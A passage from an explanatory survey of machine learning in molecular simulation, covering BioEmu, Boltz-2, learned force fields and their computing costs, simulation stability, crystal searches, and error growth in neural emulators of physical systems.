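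The samplers are compared with plain MD, which few people would choose for this job. In *Looking Under the Streetlight*, Olsson, Noé and colleagues (2026) argue that samplers should also be compared with enhanced-sampling methods, which can give the same free energies from much shorter simulations. They say papers rarely do this. Their criticism carries weight because Frank Noé led the BioEmu project and co-author Kresten Lindorff-Larsen led the Anton folding study. Lewis and colleagues say BioEmu would still need many orders of magnitude less computation than MD with enhanced sampling, but they measured its speedup against plain MD.

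The final BioEmu model also did well on harder proteins, with an average error of 0.9 kcal/mol on 17 domains that each had more than 100 microseconds of simulation. The group trained three models from scratch on 1, 10 and 100 percent of the training domains, and the error fell as the data grew. More simulation would therefore probably improve BioEmu further.

BioEmu predicted the stability of small proteins with an average error below 0.9 kcal/mol relative to experiment and a rank correlation of about 0.6. Its training set excluded proteins whose sequences were more than 40 percent similar to a test protein. The error was about 1 kcal/mol for test proteins near that limit and smaller when the training set included more similar proteins.

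### Known shapes and hidden pockets

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether BioEmu can produce protein shapes that experiments have found. They counted a shape as found if at least 0.1 percent of the samples came close to it, so these tests don't show whether BioEmu produces each shape in the right proportion. For proteins whose parts swing open and closed, BioEmu found 83 percent of the known structures. For proteins in which part of the chain unfolds, it found 70 percent of the folded shapes and 81 percent of the partly unfolded ones.

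In 34 cases of hidden pockets from the literature, BioEmu found 86 percent of the shapes that proteins take with a small molecule bound, but only 56 percent of the shapes they take alone. Lewis and colleagues also suspect that this bias towards bound shapes, described earlier, comes from the surplus of bound structures in the Protein Data Bank.

This bias may not matter to a chemist who only wants to find places a drug could bind, since the pockets do appear. But to judge how good a target a pocket is, the chemist also needs to know how often it opens. If a pocket is open 1 percent of the time, a drug that needs it open binds about 2.7 kcal/mol more weakly (kT ln 100) than it would if the pocket were always open. A sampler that exaggerates how often the pocket opens therefore makes it look like a better target than it is.

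### Independent tests of BioEmu

Zha and colleagues tested BioEmu on routine MD analyses. For 39 of 50 proteins, it agreed well with MD on which parts of the chain are flexible. It also reproduced most contacts between amino acids and most correlated motions.

Agreement on flexibility is weaker evidence than it seems. Olsson and colleagues used a long simulation of a domain that moves between three shapes to compute the flexibility of each part of the chain, both within each shape and over the whole run. The results were nearly identical, so a model that never left one shape could pass this test. The MD runs in Zha and colleagues' comparison were also short, at 300 nanoseconds per protein, so they probably missed many slow changes of shape.

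Short references can also make a good model look bad. Olsson and colleagues describe a sampler that produced states missing from its short reference simulations. A reviewer would normally count such states as errors, but longer simulations and enhanced sampling later confirmed that they were real.

BioEmu did worse on questions about mutations. Zha and colleagues tested it on three proteins with known cancer mutations, some that drive the disease and some that are harmless. The driver mutations should change a protein's mix of shapes more, but BioEmu's samples didn't separate the two groups. The third training stage included many mutants, but it trained the model on folding and unfolding, not on shifts between folded shapes.

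They also docked candidate drugs to BioEmu's structures. Compared with docking to a single measured structure, this separated real binders from decoys better for six of ten proteins and worse for three. The share of real binders at the top of the list, which matters more when a laboratory can test only a few compounds, improved for only three. Structures from three 500-nanosecond MD runs per protein didn't help with any of the ten, so BioEmu did better than the MD that a typical laboratory could run.

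Designed proteins are a harder test because they have no natural relatives. *Static Recovery Is Not Dynamic Stability* (2026) compares BioEmu's samples for ten designed proteins with reference simulations. BioEmu scored 0.49 for overlap in contacts, where 1 is perfect, and a separate set of MD runs scored 0.64. For the seven proteins whose free-energy landscapes could be compared, the average correlation with the reference was 0.33 for MD and −0.14 for BioEmu. BioEmu's landscapes were no better than chance, though the sample is small and even the MD runs agreed only moderately with the reference.

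BioEmu can also get the basic fold wrong. *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) started from the 20 peptides that a benchmark had ranked hardest for AlphaFold and found three that BioEmu also misfolded. These selected cases give little indication of how often BioEmu fails on ordinary proteins. But BioEmu depends on AlphaFold to process the sequence, and the review *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) warns that an incorrect starting structure can carry over into the whole set of predicted shapes.

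### BioEmu2

Microsoft's second version handles several molecules at once, including DNA, RNA, drugs and ions, and produces every atom except hydrogen. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, released November 2026) reports two scores against MD. Coverage is the number of simulated states the model reaches, divided by the number that an equally large random sample of the simulation would reach. It was about 50 percent for single proteins and protein pairs, and over 100 percent for proteins with small molecules. The free-energy error was 0.7 to 1.2 kcal/mol.

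Coverage and error have to be read together, because the error is calculated only for the states that BioEmu2 sampled. A state it misses entirely lowers the coverage but doesn't raise the error. For single proteins, the first BioEmu is still better, probably because BioEmu2 has not yet been trained on measured stabilities.

BioEmu2 can also imitate motion. Given a structure and a time lag, it samples a structure that the molecule might have after that time, and repeating this produces a trajectory. The developers trained it on pairs of frames from the same MD run. On 78 systems, they measured how quickly the slowest motions lost correlation with their starting point over 100 nanoseconds. For most systems, the difference between BioEmu2 and MD was no larger than the difference between two halves of the MD data. Where it was larger, BioEmu2's motions were mostly too fast.

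The most ambitious demonstration models a disordered protein chain, PUMA, binding to its partner, MCL-1, and folding onto it. It consists of 500 trajectories of 6.5 milliseconds each, more than 3 seconds in all. Anton 3, at 100 microseconds a day, would take almost 90 years to simulate that much. The chain bound in 78 percent of the trajectories, and about three-quarters of those first passed through a state with a misplaced helix.

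Nobody knows whether real molecules take this route. Nearly all the training data on motion came from simulations of at most 1 microsecond, and the model's trajectories are thousands of times longer. Gastegger and colleagues call predictions of slow kinetics experimental and say users should treat them as "qualitative hypotheses".

### Predicting how strongly a drug binds

Drug companies already pay for one kind of free-energy simulation. Free-energy perturbation (FEP) compares two similar drug molecules, A and B, by changing A into B in small steps during a simulation. The program does this once in the protein's binding site and once in plain water. The difference in binding strength is

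ΔΔG = ΔG_site − ΔG_water

The change is chemically impossible, but free energy depends only on the start and end states, so the route doesn't matter.

Boltz-2, an open model from MIT and the drug company Recursion, predicts binding strength directly. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) report in *Boltz-2* that it is more than 1,000 times as fast as FEP. They trained its binding predictor on about 1.2 million measured strengths and on large screens that record only whether a compound binds. On four standard FEP test proteins, its predictions correlated with experiment at 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. They describe this as approaching FEP's accuracy.

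Passaro and colleagues got less favorable results on a harder test of their own, which used eight private Recursion data sets. The correlation was above 0.55 for three of them and limited for the other five. They add that the performance of free energy perturbation (FEP) also varies across proteins when nobody prepares the inputs by hand.

A model can get part of its score on public benchmarks without any information about the protein. *STORM* (2026), which presents a rival model, reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.66 for Boltz-2 on three benchmarks and about 0.34 on a fourth. It also reports that a control given only the drug molecule, with no information about its target, reached 0.51 on OpenFE, a public set of 876 measurements. Much of a model's apparent skill on such a set may therefore come from general features of the drugs.

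The largest independent test gives mixed evidence. In *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Boltz-2 on 38,482 compounds for two proteins, a coronavirus protease and tankyrase 2, a cancer target. It took about 75 seconds per compound, or roughly 34 days for all of them on one processor. They compared its predictions with results from ESMACS, their own simulation method, which is faster and more approximate than FEP. The correlation was 0.24 for the protease and 0.45 for tankyrase 2, but there was no correlation among the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein.

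Correlation was lacking at the top partly because Boltz-2's predictions for those 100 compounds lay within 1 kcal/mol of each other, while two runs on the same compound could differ by about 1.5 kcal/mol. A chemist could use such a model to discard unpromising compounds but not to choose among the best.

ESMACS is also a doubtful standard for comparison. Wan and colleagues checked both methods against laboratory measurements for tankyrase 2, and the correlation was 0.77 for Boltz-2 and 0.23 for ESMACS. But many of those measurements were in Boltz-2's training data, so the result can't show how well Boltz-2 would do on new compounds.

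Other tests fit the idea that Boltz-2 is better at separating binders from non-binders than at ranking binders by strength. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), a review, cites a test on hits from very large screens. Boltz-2 had about a 75 percent chance of scoring a real binder above a non-binder, against 58 to 65 percent for docking. On a varied set of ten proteins, though, it barely beat docking at predicting binding strength and took longer. *ToolMol* (2026) compares both methods with a rigorous free-energy simulation on 32 known compounds for one cancer target. Boltz-2 accounted for 42 percent of the variation in the simulated binding strengths, and docking for 9 percent.

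Researchers disagree about whether Boltz-2 has learned physics. According to the antiviral review, the binding strength it predicts hardly changes when testers move the drug or mutate the binding site, which suggests that it interpolates between known drugs. But one researcher found that Boltz-2 didn't repeat an error in its training data and took this as a sign that it had learned physics. One case is weak evidence, since a model that averages over many similar compounds could also smooth out a single wrong value.

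Boltz-2's structures don't always help FEP either. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes that predicted complexes can look right by the usual measures and still fail as starting points, because FEP is sensitive to small errors in atom positions.

### How much of the speedup is prepaid

BioEmu is fast largely because it learned from simulations that Microsoft or others had already run. The 2019 graphics processor mentioned earlier simulates about 1.2 microseconds a day, so the 200 milliseconds of training simulations would take it about 4 million hours, though probably less because many of the training proteins are small. Replacing an Anton-length run saves between 2,000 and 100,000 hours, so by the break-even formula BioEmu would save as much computing time as its training simulations used after somewhere between 40 and 2,000 proteins. If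 enhanced sampling made each conventional calculation a hundred times faster, BioEmu would need between 4,000 and 200,000 proteins to break even, and its speedup per query would fall to two or three orders of magnitude.

Boltz-2's binding predictor learned mostly from decades of laboratory measurements in drug chemistry instead of free energy perturbation (FEP) simulations, so it can be more accurate than a simulation for well-studied targets.

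Olsson and colleagues think a break-even count is the wrong measure for a model that works on any protein. They compare generating its training data to developing a force field, work that nobody divides by the number of later users. But they accept this comparison only for a model that has been shown to work on molecules unlike those in its training set. For any other model, they would count the computation used to generate the data against the systems on which the model has been shown to work.

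For BioEmu, that range is single, water-soluble protein chains at about 27 °C. Membranes and drugs are missing from both the model and its training data. Rare states are a separate problem, which even a perfect sampler would have. With 10,000 samples, a state more than about 5.5 kcal/mol less stable than the main one will usually not appear. In *Unlocking hidden biomolecular conformational landscapes in diffusion models at inference time*, Richman, Suomivuori and colleagues (2025) note that two proteins, barnase and barstar, bind so tightly that a perfect sampler would produce them unbound about once in 10¹⁴ samples. They push the sampler towards rare shapes and then correct how often each shape appears, as enhanced sampling does for MD. The correction recovers the model's own distribution, including any errors in it.

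Users get little warning when a prediction falls outside a model's training range. Unlike AlphaFold, BioEmu doesn't estimate its own reliability. Boltz-2 does, but in Wan and colleagues' test all 38,482 compounds got a reliability score above 0.8 out of 1, even though Boltz-2 placed about 11 percent of those tested on the coronavirus protease far from the known binding site.

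## Machine-learned force fields: benchmark scores and long simulations

BioEmu and Boltz-2 predict results without running a simulation, whereas a learned force field is used within a simulation and replaces only the quantum calculation that would otherwise supply the forces. Researchers use one when they need to see how a process unfolds, or when atoms form and break bonds, which ordinary classical force fields don't allow.

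### How a network learns forces

Developers train the network on structures that already have DFT results. For N atoms, each DFT calculation gives one energy and 3N force values, because each atom's force has three components. Developers adjust the network until its energies and forces match these values, and they usually give the forces most of the weight. Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026) weighted forces at 95 percent and energy at 5 percent in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*.

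Most networks predict only the energy E. The program then gets the force on atom i from how E changes as that atom moves:

F_i = −∂E/∂x_i

Forces that come from an energy in this way conserve it, so an isolated system does not heat up or cool down on its own. Some networks predict the forces directly, which is faster but does not guarantee that energy is conserved.

Because each atom's contribution to E depends only on its surroundings, a network can learn from structures small enough for DFT and then simulate much larger ones made of similar neighbourhoods. Structures in Meta's OMol25 dataset average 50 atoms, while some learned force fields run on billions. The surroundings typically end at a cutoff of 5 to 18 ångströms, according to *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026). But electrical forces reach beyond any cutoff, and most general-purpose models leave out the distant part,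 which matters in proteins and other large assemblies. A few recent models include it, but their computing time grows faster than the number of atoms.

Building symmetry into a network reduces the training data it needs. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates its forces with it. A network without this rule built in has to learn it from examples in many orientations. Simple networks such as SchNet use only the distances between atoms, which rotation doesn't affect. Later ones such as NequIP and MACE also carry directions through the calculation, and these rotate with the molecule. In the liquid water tests in *Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), NequIP gave accurate simulations after training on 1,000 structures. DeepPot-SE, which doesn't carry directions in this way, needed 90,000 to do as well, though it ran more than 20 times as fast.

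### What the training sets cost

Until a few years ago, researchers usually trained a new network for each material. General-purpose models now cover most of the periodic table. *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that Meta's UMA Small was trained on about 500 million structures and has 150 million parameters, of which it uses about 6 million for any one structure. Two of the largest datasets are OMol25, for molecules, and OMat24, for solid materials. *Zatom-2* (2026) reports that OMat24 has about 118 million DFT calculations.

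Levine and colleagues report that generating OMol25 took 6.6 billion processor-core-hours, or about 750,000 years on one core. The average calculation took roughly 47 core-hours. Meta ran nearly all of the calculations on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

Training takes far less computing than this. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials*, trained the small DPA4C models on OMol25 in 34 to 341 hours on one graphics processor. A much larger network, Equiformer V3, took about 7,300 hours on OMat24.

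The break-even formula gives about 140 million queries for OMol25, as many as it has calculations. A simulation of a 50-atom molecule with 1-femtosecond steps makes that many queries in 140 nanoseconds of simulated time, which takes 16 days on one graphics processor at 10 milliseconds a query. Nobody would have used 6.6 billion core-hours to run that one simulation without a model, so the models' main benefit is that they make such runs possible.

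### Speed against DFT and against classical formulas

*A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* gives timings for all three methods on naphthalene, a molecule of 18 atoms. On four processor cores, one step in optimizing its structure took 29,300 milliseconds with DFT, 29 to 471 with nine learned models, and 0.15 with a classical force field. The learned models were about 60 to 1,000 times as fast as DFT and about 200 to 3,000 times as slow as the classical force field. A graphics processor cut the learned models' time to between 9 and 77 milliseconds.

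The speed advantage of learned force fields over DFT grows with the size of the system. For the 149-atom nanocrystal in Usman and colleagues' study, a DFT step took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, while a step with each of five learned force fields took 6 to 66 milliseconds on one.

The speed gap between learned and classical force fields varies more. *Performance of universal machine-learned potentials with explicit long-range interactions in biomolecular simulations* (2025) reports that a small learned model was 4 to 50 times slower than a standard classical force field in simulations of proteins and other biomolecules, depending on the number of atoms. The gap would probably have been wider if the classical force field had run in a dedicated MD program instead of PyTorch, a framework for neural networks. The classical force field's errors relative to DFT were typically at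 least ten times as large as the learned model's.

Speeds for large systems are easier to compare in atom-steps per second, the number of atoms times the number of steps per second. Li, Xue and colleagues measured this for several general-purpose models on an Nvidia H20, with systems large enough to use the processor fully. The force errors are averages over OMat24 test structures, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å). One electronvolt (eV) is about 23 kcal/mol.

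| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Million atom-steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| NEP89 | 270 | 8.6 |
| DPA4C-Nano | 140 | 16.5 |
| DPA4C-Plus | 99 | 2.2 |
| MACE-Omat-Medium | 78 | 0.012 |
| Equiformer V3 | 44 | 0.0004 |

The models ran in different software, so small differences in speed mean little. But the most accurate model is about 40,000 times slower than the fastest. On the same hardware, DPA4C-Nano was also 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as MEAM, a classical formula for metals and semiconductors. DPA4C-Nano replaces much of its network with a lookup table, and each atom exchanges information with its neighbours only once.

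For some materials, a learned force field can now be at least as fast as a classical one if a larger error is acceptable. The loss of accuracy is greater for molecules. On OMol25 structures with unfamiliar compositions, the average error in total energy was 17 kcal/mol for DPA4C-Plus and 41 for DPA4C-Nano, compared with 1.8 for eSEN, a slower network from Meta. Part of the error cancels when a chemist compares two shapes of one molecule, but the DPA4C models are still poorly suited to chemistry that depends on differences of 1 kcal/mol.

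### About 300 years for one millisecond

A large simulation can have high throughput and still cover little simulated time per day. At DPA4C-Nano's rate, a million atoms take about 0.06 seconds per step, so a simulation with 1-femtosecond steps covers about 1.4 nanoseconds a day.

Shrinking the system speeds up each step only to a point, because a graphics processor can't divide one step of a thousand atoms into enough parallel work to finish it in microseconds. *MatCalc* (2026) reports 31 to 89 milliseconds per step for 1,000 atoms with several current models on an Nvidia A100. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) reports that its own recent MACE model ran 1.4 to 2.2 million steps a day, or about 2 nanoseconds a day, in real MD runs on a newer H100.

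Suppose a model is faster than that and takes 10 milliseconds per force evaluation. One millisecond of simulated time at 1 femtosecond per step needs 10¹² steps, so the run takes

10¹² × 0.01 s = 10¹⁰ s ≈ 320 years

Simulating a millisecond with DFT at 20 seconds a step would take over 600,000 years. The learned model avoids the quantum calculation at each step but doesn't reduce the number of steps. Anton 3 simulates a millisecond in about ten days, but it uses a classical force field.

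The time step is often shorter than in classical simulations, which typically reach 2 femtoseconds by holding the bonds to hydrogen rigid. A chemist can't do that when studying how those bonds break. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) instead reduces the computation per step. Atoms move only 0.001 to 0.01 ångströms per step at room temperature, so the network can start each calculation from its last result. This cuts the computation by a factor of 2 to 5 at the same force accuracy, which would shorten the 320 years to between 64 and 160.

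Supercomputers speed up molecular simulations less than one might expect from their size. In *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used 12,000 nodes of Japan's Fugaku to speed up simulations with a neural-network force field from 4.7 to 149 simulated nanoseconds per day. At that rate, simulating one millisecond would take about 18 years.

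Recent records have mostly been for size. In 2026, a team led by the physicist Lin-Wang Wang simulated 1.62 trillion atoms with a learned force field, according to 虎嗅网's *超算最高奖得主：光靠AI，算不出好材料* (2026), a Chinese profile of Wang. A simulation that large can include the boundaries and defects that determine how a metal breaks. Wang's team is also trying to simulate atomic layer deposition, a step in chip manufacturing that can last tens of minutes. Simulating half an hour takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ steps of 1 femtosecond, and the profile describes such durations as still out of reach.

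### Low force errors and failed simulations

For years, developers ranked learned force fields by their average force error on structures held back from training. In 2022, Fu and colleagues tested whether this ranking predicted good simulations. They simulated small organic molecules, water, a peptide and a lithium-conducting solid with nine models. They called a run unstable when either bond lengths or the typical distances between atoms went far outside the range of the reference simulation.

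Force error was a poor predictor of whether simulations would be stable or accurate. On water, GemNet-T had the lowest force error, 0.7 meV/Å, but its runs lasted an average of only 25 of the planned 500 picoseconds. NequIP had twice GemNet-T's error and finished every run. DeepPot-SE had eight times GemNet-T's error and lasted about half the planned time, but it predicted almost exactly how fast water molecules spread. SphereNet had the largest error and never failed, but it got both the water's structure and its rate of spreading badly wrong.

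GemNet-T's simulations of water stayed unstable with nine times as much training data, and shorter time steps didn't help. Small local errors pushed the atoms into rare structures unlike the training examples, where the network predicted extreme forces and the simulation soon collapsed. The average error over ordinary structures hardly reflects this problem.

The architectures tested in 2022 are now old, and NequIP already did well then. But Usman and colleagues found the same mismatch in September 2026, using a 1-nanosecond room-temperature simulation of their nanocrystal. When a network failed, they ran DFT on the structures where its predictions were least certain, added them to the training data and tried again.

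| Network | Force error (meV/Å) | Time per step (ms) | Structures added | Completed 1 nanosecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 12 | 95 | no |
| MACE | 24 | 66 | 34 | yes |
| NequIP | 28 | 18 | 0 | yes |
| PaiNN | 34 | 11 | 100 | no |
| SchNet | 89 | 6 | several rounds | no |

Allegro was the most accurate but still failed, probably in part because of how the team built the test. All 3,000 training and test structures came from a single 7.5-picosecond DFT simulation, so the test structures looked much like the training ones. The 1-nanosecond run was over 100 times as long and had many more chances to reach structures unlike those in the training data. The study covers one crystal at one temperature, so it doesn't establish that NequIP is better than Allegro in general.

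The size of a force error also leaves out its direction. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, start from the rate at which a model's errors change the true energy H of the system:

dH/dt = Σ v_i · (F_i,model − F_i,DFT)

where v_i is the velocity of atom i. An error that points along an atom's motion adds energy, and one at right angles to it adds none. They simulated the boundary between lithium metal and a battery electrolyte, with 474 atoms, and changed only the directions in which the atoms started moving. One direction had an 11.6 percent larger maximum force error than the other but changed the energy 36.1 percent less. These tests lasted a femtosecond at most, so they explain how the mismatch can arise without measuring its effect on long runs.

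Dataset builders have responded to such failures. Levine and colleagues included reaction paths and stretched or squeezed clusters of molecules in OMol25. They also ran short simulations with early learned models and recomputed selected structures from them with DFT, partly to find where the models needed more data.

### Energy barriers that come out too low

A simulation can run without trouble and still give the wrong reaction rate. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Persson and Ceder (2024) found that three early general-purpose models consistently underestimated energies and forces for surfaces, defects and migrating atoms. They traced this to training data made up mostly of structures near equilibrium, which led the models to underestimate the energies of structures farther from it. They reported that training on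 a single extra DFT calculation for the material could largely correct the error.

Newer models are better, but they still have this problem in hard cases. Hänseroth, Flötotto and Dreßler (2026), in *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning*, tested nine general-purpose models on seven materials and found that none was reliable for rare or reactive events in all seven. Their hardest case was a sulfur atom jumping into an empty site in molybdenum disulfide, a layered crystal. DFT gives an energy barrier of about 0.8 eV for this jump, and the best model, PET-OAM-XL, underestimated it by about 0.3 eV.

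The rate of such a jump is proportional to exp(−barrier/kT), and kT at room temperature is about 0.026 eV. A barrier 0.3 eV too low therefore makes the jump about 100,000 times too frequent. With the correct barrier, the jump is too rare to simulate directly. If the attempt rate is about 10¹³ per second, a typical value for a solid, the jump happens once every few seconds, or once in several thousand trillion simulation steps. Hänseroth and colleagues instead computed the energy along the path of the jump.

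To try to repair the models, they then ran a long simulation with one general-purpose model, recomputed 2,000 of the simulation's structures with DFT, and trained a second model further on the results. The first model supplies only the positions of the atoms, so its errors don't enter the new training data. A half-nanosecond run with half-femtosecond steps has a million structures, so this method takes 500 times fewer DFT calculations than simulating with DFT throughout. The calculations can also run in parallel. The whole procedure, including a 1-nanosecond simulation with the finished model, took less than three days.

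After this training, most of the properties they checked were correct, but the speed at which hydroxide ions move through water was not. For the sulfur jump, 200 structures were too few, but 2,000 were enough unless an older model had chosen them. Later, repeated rounds of simulation and retraining got the barrier right with 600 DFT calculations in total. Persson and Ceder needed only one calculation, probably because a general softening is the same kind of error everywhere, while a specific barrier depends on a few unusual positions of one atom.

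It is still hard to tell when a model needs this treatment. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* notes that most general-purpose models don't estimate their own uncertainty.

### Searching for new crystals

Searches for new materials avoid the problem of long simulations, because they need only the energy of each candidate crystal at rest. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other known crystals with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Researchers can test this with DFT, but running it on millions of candidates takes too much computing, so they use a learned model to choose which candidates to test.

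*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, 2023) introduced a public benchmark of how well models pick out stable crystals. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's picks that are stable with the share of all stable crystals it finds. A perfect model scores 1. Learned force fields did best, scoring 0.57 to 0.82. The best models on the public leaderboard have since passed 0.9.

The 10,000 crystals that a model rated most stable included up to six times as many stable ones as a random selection of the same size. At that rate, finding each new stable crystal takes about a sixth as many DFT calculations. This gain is much smaller than the thousandfold speedup of a single energy calculation, but about one in six of the benchmark's candidates is stable, so even a perfect filter could improve on chance only about sixfold. The gain can be much larger in searches where stable crystals are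 rarer.

The best-known search is GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. A learned model screened candidates, DFT checked the promising ones, and the DFT results became new training data for the model. The search produced about 2.2 million candidate crystals, and about 381,000 of them entered the updated list of stable structures.

Materials chemists disputed how much this was worth. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the entries were small variations on known crystals, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. DeepMind had reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that the method finds crystals that can exist, but little evidence that the list helped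 anyone, because those laboratories made the structures without it.

Both sides can be right, because GNoME predicted only whether a material is stable according to DFT, which here describes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. Only laboratory work can settle whether anyone can make the material or would want to.

Searches still run DFT on their best candidates partly because selecting the lowest predicted energies out of millions favours candidates whose energies the model underestimates. The top of the list is therefore less reliable than the model's average error suggests.

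### Special-purpose chips for learned force fields

If a simulation can't use fewer steps, each step has to be faster, which is what Anton's designers worked on. A learned force field that took one microsecond per step would simulate a millisecond in under 12 days, but getting there from 10 milliseconds per step requires a 10,000-fold speedup.

So far the fastest machines run classical formulas. The Cerebras wafer reached 1.144 million steps per second for 200,000 atoms in *Breaking the mold* (2024), but it used the same simple type of force field for metals as Santos and colleagues. *Characterizing Machine Learning Force Fields as Emerging Molecular Dynamics Workloads* (2026) found that, as of March 2026, none of the work on Cerebras, Anton or MDGRAPE had addressed learned force fields.

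The obstacle is the amount of arithmetic an accurate network needs. Anton's pipelines look up the force between two atoms in a table, while the network passes a long list of numbers for every atom through several layers. If the system is spread over several chips, those numbers have to travel between them, but with DPA4C the chips exchange only the positions and types of atoms. Its developers built it for graphics processors, and 1,024 of these simulated 2 billion atoms with little loss of efficiency. Exchanging so little data should also suit a machine like Anton, though nobody seems to have tried it.

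A few groups have designed chips for the networks themselves, mainly to reduce the time processors spend moving numbers to and from memory. *High-speed and low-power molecular dynamics processing unit (MDPU) with ab initio accuracy* estimates that one such chip could cut the time and power of learned MD about a thousandfold. In the 10-millisecond example, that would cut the time needed to simulate one millisecond to about 116 days. *NVNMD-v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network designed together with an accelerator that computes inside its memory. The first version could handle at most four chemical elements, and the new one aims at complex alloys. The drawback of such specialized chips is that networks change faster than hardware. Anton's designers could build the force formula into silicon because it had barely changed in decades.

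Most groups therefore rely on chips that the AI industry pays for. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) calls this an enormous boost but warns that a few vendors decide how the chips develop. Better software for the same chips also helps. In *Wisevolve Potential Engine*, Bu and Fan (2026) made a family of simple learned force fields about 3.5 times as fast, with a median of 109 million atom-steps per second on one consumer graphics card. The 2019 graphics processor in the Anton comparison reached roughly the same speed with a classical force field.

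According to D. E. Shaw Research's *Core Technologies*, the group sometimes trains neural networks on Anton runs. It also uses machine learning to greatly increase the number of possible drug compounds it can evaluate with a given amount of Anton time.

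## How errors build up when a model is fed its own output

A learned force field supplies the forces at every step of a simulation, so an error at one step changes the structure the model receives at the next. The same happens in any closed loop, where a model's output becomes its next input. Developers usually train and test models on single steps that start from correct states, but a simulation may take thousands or billions of steps, nearly all of them from states the model itself produced.

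### Three patterns of growth

Suppose a solver P takes the true state u_n to the next one, and a network f imitates that step. If the network's state is off by e_n, its error one step later is

e_{n+1} = [f(u_n + e_n) − f(u_n)] + [f(u_n) − P(u_n)]

The left bracket is what the network turns the old error into, and the right bracket is the new error it makes on a correct state. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, start from this identity, which is exact. The total can grow in three ways:

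- If every step adds an error b in the same direction, and old errors neither grow nor shrink, the total after n steps is n·b.
- If each step's error has a typical size σ and a random direction, many errors cancel, and the total is about √n·σ.
- In a chaotic system, a small error e₀ grows to about e₀·exp(n/T). T is the Lyapunov time, here the number of steps in which an error grows by a factor of 2.7. Growth stops once the error is as large as the difference between two unrelated states.

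Cutting a network's error per step to a tenth keeps it within a given tolerance ten times as long if the errors are a steady bias, and a hundred times as long if they are independent. In a chaotic system, it adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times (the natural logarithm of 10).

*Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) gives a general bound on the error, which grows at most linearly if the network never magnifies the difference between two inputs and can grow geometrically if it does. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) gives an example of mild growth in a network tested on equations for the firing of nerve cells. After 50 steps, the error was about 0.5 percent in one variable and 0.7 percent in the other. The network reproduced the shape of the cycle, but its timing slowly drifted.

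### How much of the growth is chaos

Chaos often accounts for little of the error in a failed run. One of Bangera and Gupta's networks imitated a standard chaotic equation with a one-step error of 0.4 percent, but its forecasts lost skill within four steps. The equation's Lyapunov time is 57 steps, so chaos increases an error by only about 7 percent in four steps.

To separate the causes, Bangera and Gupta took each network's one-step errors, calculated how the solver would have carried them forward, and divided the network's actual error by that calculated error. A ratio near 1 means that the network magnifies errors about as much as the physics does. They then retrained the networks to respond to small disturbances as the solver does. This clearly helped all 20 networks with a ratio of at least 4, but only 1 of the 34 with a ratio of 1.25 or less. The low-ratio networks needed better one-step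 accuracy instead. The networks were small, the equations had one dimension, and the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results.

Errors build up in a similar way in three-dimensional turbulence. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured time in turnover times. One turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to turn over once, and it spans 20 network steps. The gap between two solver runs that start slightly apart grows by a factor of 2.7 every 1.15 turnover times, or 23 steps. At that rate, a 5 percent error, about what their basic network made in one step, would grow to about 14 percent over 23 steps. The network's flow instead blew up after 21 steps. The network magnified some disturbances by as much as 2.86 times per step, while the largest magnification the team found in the solver was 1.04. The training data contained only states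 that a real flow visits, so they included no examples of how such disturbances should develop.

Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, also found that errors typically grew a few times faster than chaos alone would explain.

### One trajectory or long-run averages

Chaos still limits how far ahead any model can predict the exact state of a flow. When Dai and colleagues started two solver runs from states that differed by 0.1 percent, the flows stayed closely matched for seven turnover times but had little in common after ten. Beyond that point an exact prediction is meaningless, but researchers often don't need one. Climate scientists, for example, want to know the typical weather of a decade.

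Duraisamy treats reproducing a flow's average spectrum and predicting its next state as separate skills, and a network can do the first with no skill at the second. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) presents a generative model whose simulated flow still looked plausible after 9,998 frames. Rival networks had lower errors only for the first few steps and quickly lost the fine detail.

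Over long runs, Dai and colleagues saw the energy blow up, the flow freeze, or the flow keep moving with the wrong mix of large and small eddies. Checking the energy isn't enough to catch a freeze. With one version of their network, the energy stayed in the normal range for 674 steps, but the flow had stopped moving by step 86.

### A network inside a collapsing star

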